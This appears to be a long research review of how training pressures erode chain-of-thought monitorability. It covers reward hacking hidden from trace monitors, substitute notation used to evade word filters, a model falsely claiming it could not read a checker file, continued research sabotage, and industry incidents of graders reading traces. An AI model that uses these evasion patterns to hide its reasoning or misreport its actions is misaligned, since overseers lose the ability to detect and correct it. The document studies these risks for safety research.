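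The clearest hint that a deployed model's language has changed is the odd vocabulary in traces from OpenAI's o3. *How AI is learning to think in secret* calls this dialect "Thinkish" and proposes asking another copy of the model to translate it. This could work even though Sullivan and Koller's models had trouble understanding each other, since an exact copy has the same weights and should be able to interpret the dialect. Developers would still have to trust the copy to translate accurately.

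Both outcomes can make traces shorter, so length alone can't tell them apart. Other measurements should:

| As training continues | If the language changes | If the trace gets thinner |
|---|---|---|
| Outside readers' ratings of clarity | Fall | Stay high |
| Effect of paraphrasing the trace | Accuracy drops | Little change |
| Accuracy with no trace | Little change | Rises, if the model is doing more silently |
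| An exact copy's advantage over other models in following the trace | Grows | Stays small |
| Separate training runs | Develop different wording | Still read alike |

If the model only omits things from its trace, its accuracy without a trace may not change. Omission would instead show up as monitors increasingly missing planted hints while the traces remain easy to read.

### What OpenAI's chief scientist reported

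Early in 2026, OpenAI found an encouraging trend in controllability, models' ability to change their traces on request. In two families of open-weight models, controllability rose somewhat with model size but fell quickly with more post-training and longer thinking. On that trend, further reinforcement learning should have made models worse at disguising their reasoning.

By September the company had become more pessimistic. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on trace monitoring was "progressively diminishing". The essay gives no figures, but the admission carries some weight because Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist and the essay describes such monitoring as the company's primary bet for checking whether alignment training works.

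Pachocki gives three reasons. First, models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to separate them from the unsupervised trace. Second, models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Third, better pretraining has made models much more capable without written reasoning.

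The essay is good evidence that monitoring is getting harder, but weak evidence that traces are drifting from English into a private language, since none of these changes is itself such a drift. As models become able to do more without writing out their reasoning, their traces should contain less of it, and Pachocki attributes this growing ability to pretraining, not to rewards for correct answers. Supervising a model's messages could cause the spillover that Korbak and colleagues described. A model that can manipulate its reasoning could use that skill to encode it, but could also just leave things out.

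Pachocki doesn't think the decline is inevitable. The essay proposes studying how different training objectives interact, and combining trace monitoring with monitors that read a model's activations.

### Competition between developers

Developers who value readable traces may still give them up to keep pace with rivals. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project made this argument in 2025, expecting researchers to find that much more reinforcement learning turns traces into an efficient alien language, or that neuralese improves performance. Executives would then have to abandon readable traces, fall behind, or coordinate with each other and with governments. Kokotajlo thought most would abandon readable traces. The scenario *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo co-wrote, has developers adopting neuralese in 2027. *An idea for avoiding neuralese architectures* quotes the scenario's fallback predictions,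 in which developers train models to think in efficient artificial languages or train English traces to look nice.

In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Delaney, Guest and Araujo describe this as a coordination problem whose difficulty depends on the "monitorability tax", the cost to a developer of keeping its models monitorable. Suppose that dropping readable traces saves a developer 5 units, loses it 2 through harder debugging, and creates 10 units of risk shared equally among ten developers. The developer bears only 1 unit of that risk, so it gains 2 units overall, while the group loses 7.

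Developers have no incentive to leave text behind if doing so saves little or has large drawbacks for them. *What is neuralese?* points out that the benefits were mostly theoretical. That objection has weakened since the press reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passes text through some of its layers repeatedly, which is a limited step towards reasoning in activations. Pachocki responded that the depth of computation in OpenAI's frontier models was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and that confused reporting should not set off a race.

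Developers may lose more from unreadable traces than the argument from competition assumes. According to *13 Arguments*, companies use traces to debug models and detect misuse, and a commenter on the post adds that traces help researchers see what a model is bad at and design training to fix it. Pachocki expects AI progress to depend increasingly on confidence in monitoring, which would make readable traces valuable even to a developer that cared only about speed. DeepSeek rewarded its R1 model for keeping to one language to make its traces more readable, even though, as Sullivan and Koller note, this lowered performance. But another commenter on *13 Arguments* expects every company to adopt neuralese once it works meaningfully better, and DeepSeek's modest sacrifice doesn't show what a company would do if the performance gap were large.

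Coordination could change the incentives. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, recommends shared norms and published evaluations. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) calls for companies to share evidence on how architecture and training methods affect monitorability. In *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic proposes a firmer rule, under which companies would use a model internally only if it could not carry out sophisticated sabotage without a monitor catching it, even after serious efforts to draw out that ability. Companies could meet this standard with readable traces or with better tools for reading activations.

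One commenter objects to Hubinger that companies would be arguing over whether a model passes after they had paid to train it, when the pressure to use it is strongest. The commenter would prefer to add a ban on neuralese architectures, which companies could apply before training starts. Another commenter notes that such architectures can be defined precisely. Gradual drift in an ordinary transformer involves no single decision to forbid, so companies would have to agree on how much loss of readability is too much, measure it during training, and be willing to undo expensive work when a model exceeds the limit.

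## What penalties on the content of a trace teach a model

Drift can make traces unreadable without anyone intending it, but developers may also have reasons to train on a trace's content. A trace containing "let's hack the tests" looks bad to customers and regulators, and penalising such sentences might seem like a way to stop the hacking too. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes how laboratories have sometimes applied this kind of pressure by accident.

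A penalty on unwanted reasoning could remove both the reasoning and the behaviour. It could instead teach the model to keep the behaviour but leave its reasons out of the trace, or write them in a code. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, predicted that training against a detector of bad thoughts would produce some better thoughts and some that are harder to detect. He concluded that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes this conclusion and weighs the evidence since then.

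### Why the words go before the behaviour

Suppose a model has to write a function, and the grader runs two tests that the model can see. An honest attempt passes 60% of the time. The model can instead hard-code the two expected outputs, which always passes but produces a useless function. This is reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the developer didn't intend. Passing earns a reward of 1, and the model loses 0.8 if a monitor finds a mention of hard-coding in the trace.

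Hard-coding two outputs takes no written plan. A more complicated hack might succeed only 30% of the time without one, and 90% of the time with a plan in a code that the model occasionally misreads. The average rewards are then:

| What the model does | Simple hack | Hack that needs a written plan |
|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem honestly | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Hacks and writes about it plainly | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 |
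| Hacks without mentioning it | 1 | 0.3 |
| Hacks and writes about it in code | 1 | 0.9 |

Penalizing traces that mention reward hacking makes open hacking the worst choice without making honesty the best one. When the hack is simple, the model gets the most reward by still using it but not mentioning it in the trace. Describing the hack in a code would earn the same reward, but the model can learn to leave out a sentence far more easily than it can invent a code.

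With the complicated hack, the model loses too much reward if it leaves the plan out of its trace. Writing the plan in a code would get the most reward if the model could find one. If it can't, honest work gets more reward than any kind of hacking, and the penalty works as the developer hoped.

Training may take a while to reach the behavior that earns the most reward. At first, the trace openly mentions nearly every hack, so hacks score worse than honest attempts and become rarer. Then an occasional hack with an innocent-looking trace earns the full reward, and training reinforces it. A developer who stopped watching after the initial drop in hacking could easily conclude that the penalty had worked.

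A reward for clear writing doesn't create the same conflict, because a model can write clearly whichever method it uses.

### OpenAI's coding experiment

OpenAI published the first demonstration in a frontier model in March 2025, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Bowen Baker and colleagues. They trained a model on coding tasks where it could pass the tests without implementing what the task asked for. A monitor read the model's trace, and the model lost reward when the monitor found signs of this. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, the model learned to hack without making it obvious in the trace. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) also describes the result as reward hacking with benign-looking traces.

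This is evidence that the model concealed its intention, but not that it encoded its reasoning. Reasoning counts as encoded only if the model relies on the written text to produce its output, and hacks like these don't seem to require much written planning. The model could leave its intention out of the trace and still carry it out in the code it submitted, so it didn't need to disguise the plan in other words.

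In a comment on the work, Josh Levy pointed out that the monitor could read the model's reasoning but not its tool calls or edits to the code. That made concealment the easiest response, because the model had to disguise only its trace. If the monitor had also seen the edits, solving the problem honestly might have been easier than disguising both the trace and the edits. Baker and colleagues withheld the actions from the monitor to study pressure on the trace in isolation. The experiment is therefore a better guide to the effects of penalising a trace for how it reads than to training with a monitor that checks everything the model does.

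### Clear traces in front of hacked answers

In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) gave smaller models, with 7 billion parameters, three tasks, each with a built-in loophole. In a Python task, the model could see two of the three tests and could write code that passed only those two. In a mathematics task, the grader accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer. In the last task, the model translated theorems into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and the grader checked only that the translation compiled, so a trivial statement would pass.

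The monitor was another 7-billion-parameter model, which read the problem and the trace but not the answer. The model being trained received a higher reward when the monitor judged that it wasn't hacking.

On the Python task, hacking declined for about 400 steps and then came back as the model learned to write traces that got past the monitor. The reward table predicts this fall and rebound. On the other two tasks, the monitor reward slowed the growth of hacking, but the monitor also became worse at spotting it. Some concealment had appeared on those tasks even when the reward ignored the trace, and the monitor reward increased it.

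The traces did not turn into a code. Anwar and colleagues had another language model rate the finished models' traces from 0 to 4, for how easily a person could follow them and for how completely they covered the reasoning behind the answer:

| Task | Legibility without monitor reward | Legibility with it | Coverage without monitor reward | Coverage with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0.81 | 1.67 |
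| Mathematics | 3.97 | 3.95 | 2.13 | 3.27 |
| Lean | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Legibility stayed almost perfect throughout. Coverage rose on two of the tasks even though the monitor did worse, which suggests a trace can look more thorough without becoming more useful for catching a hack. A developer who tracked only these ratings could miss the problem.

These runs don't show how often models would discover such hacks unaided. The researchers fine-tuned the Python model on a few examples of test-hacking beforehand, and the prompt for the mathematics task hinted at the negative-number trick.

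In a later paper, *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained a model against a monitor on the same kind of Python task and picked out a checkpoint that hacked often and hid it well. The checkpoint hacked on 86.3% of problems, and the monitor flagged 1.4% of those hacks. The monitor also flagged 2.9% of the other attempts, so a flag had become slight evidence that the model had not hacked. Further training without feedback from the monitor partly reversed this.

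### Substitutes that carry the reasoning

In all these experiments the model could hack without much help from its trace. Skaf and colleagues instead penalized words the model needed. They trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on arithmetic, coin flips and theory-of-mind questions, which ask what a character knows or believes. The reward was the task reward minus a penalty for forbidden strings in the trace. The tasks had no loophole to exploit, and the forbidden strings were a harmless stand-in for reasoning a developer might want to suppress.

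The model found substitutes. These examples come from the preliminary experiments behind the paper, which also included a chain-of-deduction task about invented creatures:

| Task | Forbidden strings | What the model wrote instead |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking a coin | "Heads", "Tails", "H", "T" | Pairs of letters such as S and D or R and L, or lookalike characters for H and T |
| Multiplication | About 70 words and symbols for multiplying | A different Unicode character that looks like an asterisk |
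| Deduction | "tumpus", "tumpuses" | "tumpsus" |

To test whether the model's answers depended on the substitutes, the researchers used a model that had learned to write S, L and R in its coin traces. S appeared to mean "same side as before", L "tails" and R "heads". They wrote the start of the model's trace and let it continue, over 320 samples. Supplying only the label "Flip 1:" left accuracy at 98%. When they also supplied a fixed letter, accuracy fell to 50% with S, 55% with L and 56% with R.

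This is about what we should expect if the model relies on the letters. A fixed letter is wrong on roughly half of the problems, and a wrong starting side leads to a wrong final side if the model tracks every later flip correctly. But guessing would also score 50%, so the score alone can't rule out that the strange opening confused the model. The traces count against that explanation, because in them the model appeared to carry on from the supplied letter as though it were correct.

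Skaf and colleagues also found that when the penalised strings belonged to a larger class, such as names, the model learned a substitution scheme for the whole class and replaced names that had never incurred a penalty. This matters because a developer can penalise only the examples it thinks of. If the model had only memorised a replacement for each penalised string, a monitor could still look for the other strings in the trace.

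These results were hard to produce. Some runs failed, as described earlier, and the coin task was sensitive to when the penalties began. If the penalty on "H" and "T" started too soon, the model shortened its trace to almost nothing, which avoided the penalty but ruined its accuracy. The researchers had to penalise only the full words at first, wait for the model to develop a more concise style, and then add a smaller penalty for the single letters.

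The training also required raising the reward for varied output to 20 times its usual strength, to keep the model's output from becoming too uniform. A few quick runs with a 7-billion-parameter model showed no noticeable difference in behavior. The effort involved suggests that this kind of penalty won't reliably produce even a simple code in a small model.

### How much a word filter can prove

An obvious objection is that Skaf and colleagues' monitor was only a list of strings. Anyone can follow the argument in "each tumpsus is a rompus", read a lookalike asterisk as multiplication, and recognize S and D as natural abbreviations for "same" and "different". One reader of the preliminary results suggested that the model itself, used as a monitor, might have understood these substitutions. On this view, the experiments show that models can get around a bad filter, which is hardly surprising,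 and provide little evidence about reasoning that people can't read.

The objection is right that most of these traces are readable. A person could follow them without a key, so they are not encoded reasoning by the definitions used here. The three-letter coin traces come closest, because a reader would have to work out that S refers to the previous flip while L and R do not.

But the string-matching experiments do show, as the coding experiments could not, that the penalty changed the model's notation but not its method when a task needed the trace. The model also generalised the new notation beyond the penalised strings. A better monitor would catch these substitutes, so the model would lose reward for them too. The experiments don't show whether it would then find a notation that the better monitor can't read.

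### What happens when leaving things out stops working

Anwar and colleagues tested this more directly with a language model as the monitor. Their models solved simple equations such as 32u + 4 = 3044, and the monitor read each trace and predicted whether the answer would be right. A model earned reward for a correct answer and more reward if the monitor predicted a wrong one, so it would have done best by reasoning in a code that only it could read.

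The 3-billion-parameter model left out steps instead. When trained on the task alone, it wrote about 150 tokens and solved nearly every equation. Under pressure from the monitor, it wrote about 100 tokens and the monitor rejected almost every trace, but accuracy fell to about 60%. The model was doing the missing steps without writing them down, and it often got them wrong.

Next the researchers added a reward for traces that made the model's answer easier to predict. They calculated it from the model's own probabilities, so a trace in a private code could receive it as long as the model could read the code. Leaving out steps reduced the reward, so the combination should have favoured a code even more strongly.

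In one of five runs with this reward, the model stopped trying to mislead the monitor and wrote out its working in full. In three others, it showed more of its working but sometimes included mistakes that it ignored in its answer. In the pen problem, for example, it might write "84 − 9 = 65" and then answer 75. Such mistakes are closer to misdirection than to a code, because a person can read every line.

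In the remaining run, the model did produce strongly encoded traces, which the monitor almost always rejected, but it couldn't yet reason effectively in its code and could no longer do the task well. This was also the only one of the five runs in which the researchers had told the monitor to accept traces with missing steps. Leaving steps out was easier than encoding them, but it no longer worked reliably, so the model had to try something else. This is only one run with a small model, but the result fits the incentive.

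The larger, 7-billion-parameter model was harder to stop. It fooled the original monitor almost completely. When the researchers told the monitor to allow for missing steps, the model took much longer to fool it but eventually did so in 90% of cases. Adding the reward for predictable answers then nearly restored the monitor's accuracy, and the model stopped trying to fool it.

### What decides between honesty, silence and a code

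The reward table can be turned into a rough rule. Let s be the chance that a hidden hack succeeds, whether the model omits the plan or encodes it, and let h be the chance that honest work succeeds. The monitor flags hidden hacks with probability q and honest attempts with probability f, and each flag costs c. The hidden hack earns s − cq on average and honest work earns h − cf, so honesty pays better when

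q − f > (s − h)/c

In the simple example, s = 1, h = 0.6 and c = 0.8, so the monitor must flag hidden hacks at least 50 percentage points more often than honest attempts. The rule leaves out how easily training finds each option, but it shows how three conditions combine: how much the model needs its trace, how good the monitor is, and whether there is an honest way to earn the reward.

When a model needs its trace, s falls, because a model that leaves out its plan will often fail. If s falls below h, even a weak monitor is enough, provided it flags hacks at least as often as honest work. Other experiments support this. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* cites a 2025 finding by Emmons and colleagues that models struggle to evade monitors on tasks that require a trace. The protection lasts only while the model lacks a good code, which would raise s again. Anwar and colleagues also prove that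 a model can need a trace that doesn't help a monitor at all.

A better monitor raises q. In the extreme case from *Monitorability Is Trainable*, q − f was negative, so a heavier penalty would only have made honest work less attractive. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes an experiment by the research group FAR.AI in which a detector checked a model's activations for signs of lying. When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, the model learned to evade it and lied more than 85% of the time. When it caught more than about 80%, the model lied less than 25% of the time. FAR.AI's *The Obfuscation Atlas* also found that a large enough penalty, combined with a strong KL penalty, could produce honest models. These detectors didn't monitor traces, so the thresholds may not apply to monitors that do.

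A monitor's accuracy before training can be a poor guide to q, because training searches for cases the monitor gets wrong. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* found that a 4-billion-parameter model could evade highly accurate monitors by exploiting their systematic flaws. Monitors whose feedback gave the model more to learn from were better at suppressing hacking, but the model also evaded them more often. The researchers applied these lessons to two other tasks, giving medical advice and writing biographies, and cut hacking from 70–100% to zero. Penalties can therefore remove a behaviour, although these targeted the hacking itself and not admissions of it in the trace.

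It may also help to use monitors with different weaknesses. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes an Anthropic experiment that rewarded Claude Sonnet 3.7 for hiding backdoors in code. When the model was trained against a monitor that read both its trace and its code, it used the trace to argue that the backdoor was harmless. It planned subtler backdoors when the monitor read only the code. With both monitors, it could not use its reasoning to do better without setting off the one that read the trace.

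When honest work rarely succeeds, h is low and the rule is harder to satisfy. If honest work succeeds only 10% of the time, with s = 1 and c = 0.8, the monitor would need a gap of more than 112 percentage points, which is impossible. Anwar and colleagues' mathematics task came close to this, since they kept only problems that a reference model solved at most 10% of the time. Easier training problems should help, and *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions* found that including them can reduce hacking. In the equation task, there was no honest way to earn the full reward, because the model had to answer correctly while convincing the monitor that it would answer incorrectly.

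## Graders that shape the trace without being meant to

A developer who decides never to penalise a trace's content can still end up doing so. A grader meant to score only the answer may be given the trace by mistake, so that its scores come to depend on both. Even when the grader sees only the answer, as intended, a model that learns to keep something out of its answers may also stop writing it in its traces, which is the spillover that Korbak and colleagues expected.

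OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all disclosed mistakes of this sort in 2026, and researchers had produced spillover in a small model the year before. In the cases that show a change in the trace, the model stopped mentioning something, but none of the cases shows encoded reasoning.

### How a grader comes to read the trace

Reinforcement learning for a large model uses many environments, each a set of tasks with its own software for running the model and scoring the result. The grader is often another language model that reads a transcript of the attempt, including the trace unless someone has removed it.

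Rohin Shah and Seb Farquhar of Google DeepMind describe a tentative industry consensus that readable traces are worth preserving (Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*). But at Anthropic, a technical error exposed traces to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and the same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research speculates that many groups were building environments in parallel, that any of them could have exposed the trace to the grader, and that nobody was responsible for checking every environment.

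Anthropic had already made smaller mistakes. A separate error exposed traces from fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples to the oversight signal, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic also exposed traces from the older Opus 4, apparently because it had not made clear whether it wanted to avoid doing so.

The larger error would have been easy to find. Inspecting 100 random grader inputs would miss a fault that affects 8% of inputs only about once in 4,000 tries (0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0002), but it would miss a fault that affects 0.01% of them about 99% of the time. For rare faults, Redwood suggests an automated test that changes only the trace in finished attempts and reruns the grader to see whether the score changes. It estimates that a reasonably reliable process for catching faulty environments would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build.

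In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for seemingly keeping its traces free of this pressure. OpenAI later disclosed that an automated scan of its past training had found graders reading traces too, including in runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant.

### Google's misapplied penalty

The clearest damage occurred at Google, in a small training run that was not part of any production model. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe how a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's full safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

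During the run, features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, while words about hacking became 61% less common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

These percentages measure different things, so counts are easier to compare. If the 26% increase reflects hacking itself, 100 hacks would become 126. Unmentioned hacks would rise from about 11 to 46, while mentioned hacks would fall only from 89 to 80. On this reading, the model still mentioned most of its hacks but wrote much less about hacking overall. A developer counting suspicious words would have seen a large improvement even though the number of unmentioned hacks had quadrupled.

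A model might also stop mentioning its hacks for other reasons, such as having practised them until they need no discussion. But when Google did a similar run after removing the grader's access to the trace, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the misapplied penalty probably caused the decline.

### Why the companies found different things

OpenAI saw no clear loss of monitorability, and Anthropic's 8% figure measures how often traces were exposed, not the effect of that exposure. The three disclosures are compatible because they involved different amounts and kinds of pressure and different measurements.

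How a reward on the trace relates to the task reward probably matters most. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* classifies trace rewards as aligned with the task reward, orthogonal to it, or in conflict with it, and predicts that only conflicting rewards make traces harder to monitor. In Google's run, the two conflicted because hacking could still earn reward but writing about it lowered the reward.

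The amount of pressure depends on more than the share of training exposed. Redwood proposes a rule of thumb in its review of OpenAI's incident, based on how simple policy gradients behave at small learning rates. With the exposed share written separately, it becomes

N_eff ≈ N · f · ρ

where N is the number of attempts in training, f is the share in which the grader could read the trace, and ρ is the spread in scores caused by the trace divided by the total spread in scores. N_eff is the number of attempts, graded entirely on their traces, that would have about the same effect.

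Suppose a production run has 10 million attempts and the trace accounts for very little of the score (ρ = 0.01). Showing the grader the trace in 1.5% of attempts is then equivalent to grading 1,500 attempts on the trace alone, and showing it in 8% is equivalent to grading 8,000. If ρ were zero, showing the trace would have no effect. A run of 100,000 attempts with a penalty misapplied to all of them and ρ = 0.3 is equivalent to 30,000. A small experiment can therefore put more pressure on traces than a much larger run whose grader gives them little weight.

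Training pressure that could encourage concealment may do harm only once it is strong enough. In the coding experiment by Baker and colleagues, a little training against the monitor made the agents more capable and better aligned, and concealment appeared only with stronger optimisation.

The companies also measured different things. Google counted unmentioned hacks, the specific behavior its penalty would encourage. OpenAI tracked a general monitorability score, which could miss a narrower change.

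The behaviour of Anthropic's models doesn't establish what effect the exposure had. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* describes a test in which models had to continue work that already contained small acts of research sabotage. An early version of Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and a later version in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6 and 4% for Sonnet 4.6. When Mythos continued the sabotage, it was also much more likely than the other models to write outputs that didn't match its trace. But all three models had the same training error, so exposure alone can't explain why Mythos was worse. The mismatch also seems to involve outputs that conceal what the trace reveals, whereas training against traces should make the traces themselves less revealing.

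### How a disclosure could vanish unnoticed

OpenAI showed Redwood Research an early draft of its analysis and revised it in response to criticism. Redwood's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with OpenAI's conclusion. Redwood says the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern about deployment that learning of the incident would otherwise have caused.

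OpenAI gave two main arguments. First, giving the grader the trace made little difference to its scores. Graders with and without access to the trace agreed about as often as two graders without access whose prompts differed slightly. Second, the monitorability score stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

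This rules out a large effect, but the comparison between graders can't rule out a small one because changing the prompt already causes some disagreement. If two graders without the trace disagree 3% of the time, an additional 1% caused by the trace would be hard to detect.

Redwood describes a case that would fit all this evidence. Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned having power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader gave those attempts a lower score but otherwise ignored the trace. Over the run, the model could learn to stop mentioning the goals, with no other change in how it reasoned. The affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts, so the penalised disclosures would make up 0.015 × 0.001 of the total, or 15 in every million. (Redwood's post gives the product as 150 in a million, which is an arithmetic slip.)

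An average score could easily miss this. If a monitor succeeds in 80% of 10,000 test attempts, chance alone would typically move that score by about 0.4 percentage points. If the model used to disclose its goals in ten of those attempts and now never does, the score would fall by only 0.1 points, even if the monitor had relied on all ten disclosures.

A monitorability score may not fall when a trace loses information that matters for safety. *Monitoring Monitorability* defines monitorability by how well an observer can identify aspects of a model's actions. If a model mentions wanting power but only fixes a bug, the remark doesn't help anyone predict what the model does in that attempt. Losing the remark therefore leaves the score unchanged, even though a safety researcher would want to read it.

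A direct search would work better. If a disclosure appears in 0.1% of traces, someone who reads 3,000 traces from before the affected training has about a 95% chance of seeing it. Redwood accepts that OpenAI's staff, or models looking for anomalies on their behalf, may have read enough to notice. OpenAI told Redwood that it considered the scenario unlikely but could not share its reasons. Searching for a disclosure that nobody had thought of would be harder.

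It is still unclear how much weak pressure it takes to change a model's traces. OpenAI ran experiments on this, and in all but one of them the pressure affected more samples than it had in any released model. The properties OpenAI measured, such as how confident the trace sounded, did not change substantially. Redwood finds this compelling for those properties, but expects others to change at different speeds and would like similar experiments on rare disclosures. A framework in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, might help because it is meant to measure which training pressures make a trait more or less common.

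The scale of training makes the question harder for outsiders to answer. OpenAI treats the size of its training runs as commercially sensitive. Redwood guesses that the run for GPT-5.4 Thinking might have involved ten trillion tokens, and 15 in a million of those would still be 150 million tokens. Probably few published experiments on how quickly training damages traces have used many more tokens than that.

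Redwood puts the chance that the incident suppressed disclosures of this kind at perhaps 3%. Even if it did, Redwood expects the trace would probably still reveal it if the model tried to do something damaging. The more serious loss would be of evidence that the model had bad goals in the first place, and later models trained partly on its outputs could inherit the problem. Redwood's confidence also depends on trusting OpenAI. It says the published evidence would not convince a reader who assumed the company had chosen what to report to make itself look good.

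### When the grader reads only the answer

Removing the trace from every grader's input would prevent these incidents, but not spillover. The policy gradient shows why. Let z be the trace, y the answer, and R = r_task(y) − λ · p(y) the reward, with a penalty p that depends only on the answer. The update is proportional to

(R − b) · [∇θ log πθ(z | x) + ∇θ log πθ(y | x, z)]

The second term in the brackets makes penalised answers less likely. Because the same weights θ produce the trace, a model that learns not to write a word in its answer may also become less likely to write it in the trace.

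The first term causes a separate problem. It weights the trace's tokens by the full reward, including the penalty on the answer, so training reinforces or discourages a trace based on the answer that followed it. Suppose the penalty for mentioning a cheat in the answer is 0.5. If the model mentions the cheat in 60% of answers after a trace that discusses it, and in 20% after a trace that doesn't, the average penalties are 0.3 and 0.1. Training therefore favours traces that don't discuss the cheat, unless leaving it out lowers the success rate by more than 20 percentage points.

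This second pressure disappears once the model can keep the cheat out of its answers whatever is in the trace, because neither kind of trace then leads to a penalty. By then the model may have stopped discussing the cheat in its traces, and the reward doesn't encourage it to start again.

### Spillover in a small model

*Optimizing the final output can obfuscate CoT* (2025), a research note from the MATS training programme, tested this with the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B. Alex Turner and Alex Cloud supervised the work. The reward combined puzzle success with a penalty on the output, and no grader read the trace.

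In the simplest experiment, the model learned which objects set off a detector and had to predict whether a new object would. It lost reward for using the word "detector" in its answer and the accompanying short explanation. In some runs, the word disappeared completely from the trace.

In the second experiment, the model could pass only by cheating. Its task was to find the size of the largest island in a grid and submit the answer to a checking program through a terminal. The researchers had added a random number to the stored answer, so the program would reject the correct size. The model had to either read the stored answer in the program's file or change the file so that it accepted any answer.

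When the researchers penalised the phrase "ground truth" in the output, the model almost never wrote it in the trace either. But it kept reading the answer from a variable called GROUND_TRUTH and solved the task as often as before. By itself, this result might mean only that the model had changed its wording, as Skaf and colleagues' models did when they lost reward for using particular strings.

The researchers therefore replaced the word filter with a language model that judged whether the output mentioned reading the checking program. The judge saw neither the trace nor the commands. By the judge's standards, the model came to discuss reading the program less in both its output and its trace. In most attempts, the model claimed in its output that it couldn't read the program, even though it read it in the same turn.

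The pass rate was 11 percentage points lower with the judge's penalty than without it. This may be because the runs lasted only 10,000 attempts, rather than because keeping the cheat out of the trace made the task harder. In a run of 40,000 attempts, the pass rate reached 87%, compared with an average of 82.6% in the shorter runs, and the judge found very little discussion of the cheat in the trace. The researchers also had little difficulty producing the effect. The two words they penalised were the first they tried, though the judge took a few tries to set up.

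As in OpenAI's coding experiment, the model could cheat without writing out a plan, so these results are weak evidence about tasks where it has to work out its misbehaviour in writing. They also come from only one small model. But they show that pressure on the answer alone can suppress relevant reasoning within 10,000 attempts, which is far less training than a production run.

Spillover may also matter more than accidental grading of the trace, because developers train on answers constantly and deliberately. Redwood Research considers it very plausible that spillover affected OpenAI's models more than the small share of accidental trace grading did. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood makes a similar guess about Anthropic's models, which seem to put less of their reasoning in the trace than OpenAI's do. He suspects these models don't distinguish strongly between the trace and the output, and sometimes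 reason in the output, where ordinary training acts on that reasoning directly.

### Separating the trace from the answer

If shared weights cause spillover, using different weights should reduce it. The research note reports a test of a simplified version of a proposal by Daniel Kokotajlo, in which one model, the "mind", writes the trace and another, the "face", writes the answer. This sometimes kept "detector" in the trace, but the results varied a lot between runs. One possible reason is that the mind can still be rewarded for the face's answers even when their weights are separate. If the mind's reward includes the penalty on the answer, it can still learn to write traces that lead the face to say less.

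A developer could apply the penalty only to the answer's tokens and reward the trace's tokens for task success alone. The trace would then get no direct credit for a discreet answer, although the shared weights could still carry some caution over to it. Combining this with separate models for the trace and the answer would address both the direct credit and the shared weights, but the developer would have to train and run two models. A commenter on the research note suggests giving the trace and the answer separate vocabularies, which might make habits less likely to transfer.

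These remedies all apply within one training run, but Korbak and colleagues point out that developers can also put pressure on traces from one run to the next. Suppose an environment has ten flaws that a model can exploit, and the model writes about seven of them in its trace. A monitor that reads traces finds those seven, the developers fix them, and the next model trains in an environment with only the three flaws that the earlier model did not mention. The hacks that still earn reward are then the ones least likely to show up in a trace, even though no grader has read one.

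Google accepts some of this risk. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the company in *Gemini 4 Argon: The Model and Safety Cards* as saying that it uses signals from its monitors to harden its environments but avoids training directly against the monitors or using their outputs as a training signal. This compromise seems sensible, since training the next model in environments with known flaws would teach it to exploit them. Developers could reduce the remaining pressure by also looking for flaws in ways that don't depend on the trace, such as reading the submitted code.

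## Length penalties and token budgets

A length penalty can change what a model writes in its trace even though, unlike a grader that reads the trace, it depends only on the number of tokens. It rewards the model for every word it leaves out, including words a monitor might need, and creates an obvious incentive to use a compact code instead of English. Developers also apply this pressure on purpose. *Monitoring Monitorability* lists length penalties first among its reasons to expect traces to become harder to monitor.

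### Why developers want shorter traces

Outcome-only training doesn't reward a model for stopping sooner, since a correct answer earns the same reward after 50 tokens as after 2,000 (*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, 2026). In an extreme example from *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, Arora and Zanette (2025) asked a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model what 1 + 1 is, and it wrote more than a page. It counted apples, blocks and fingers, considered binary and Boolean algebra, cited Peano's axioms, and repeatedly reached 2.

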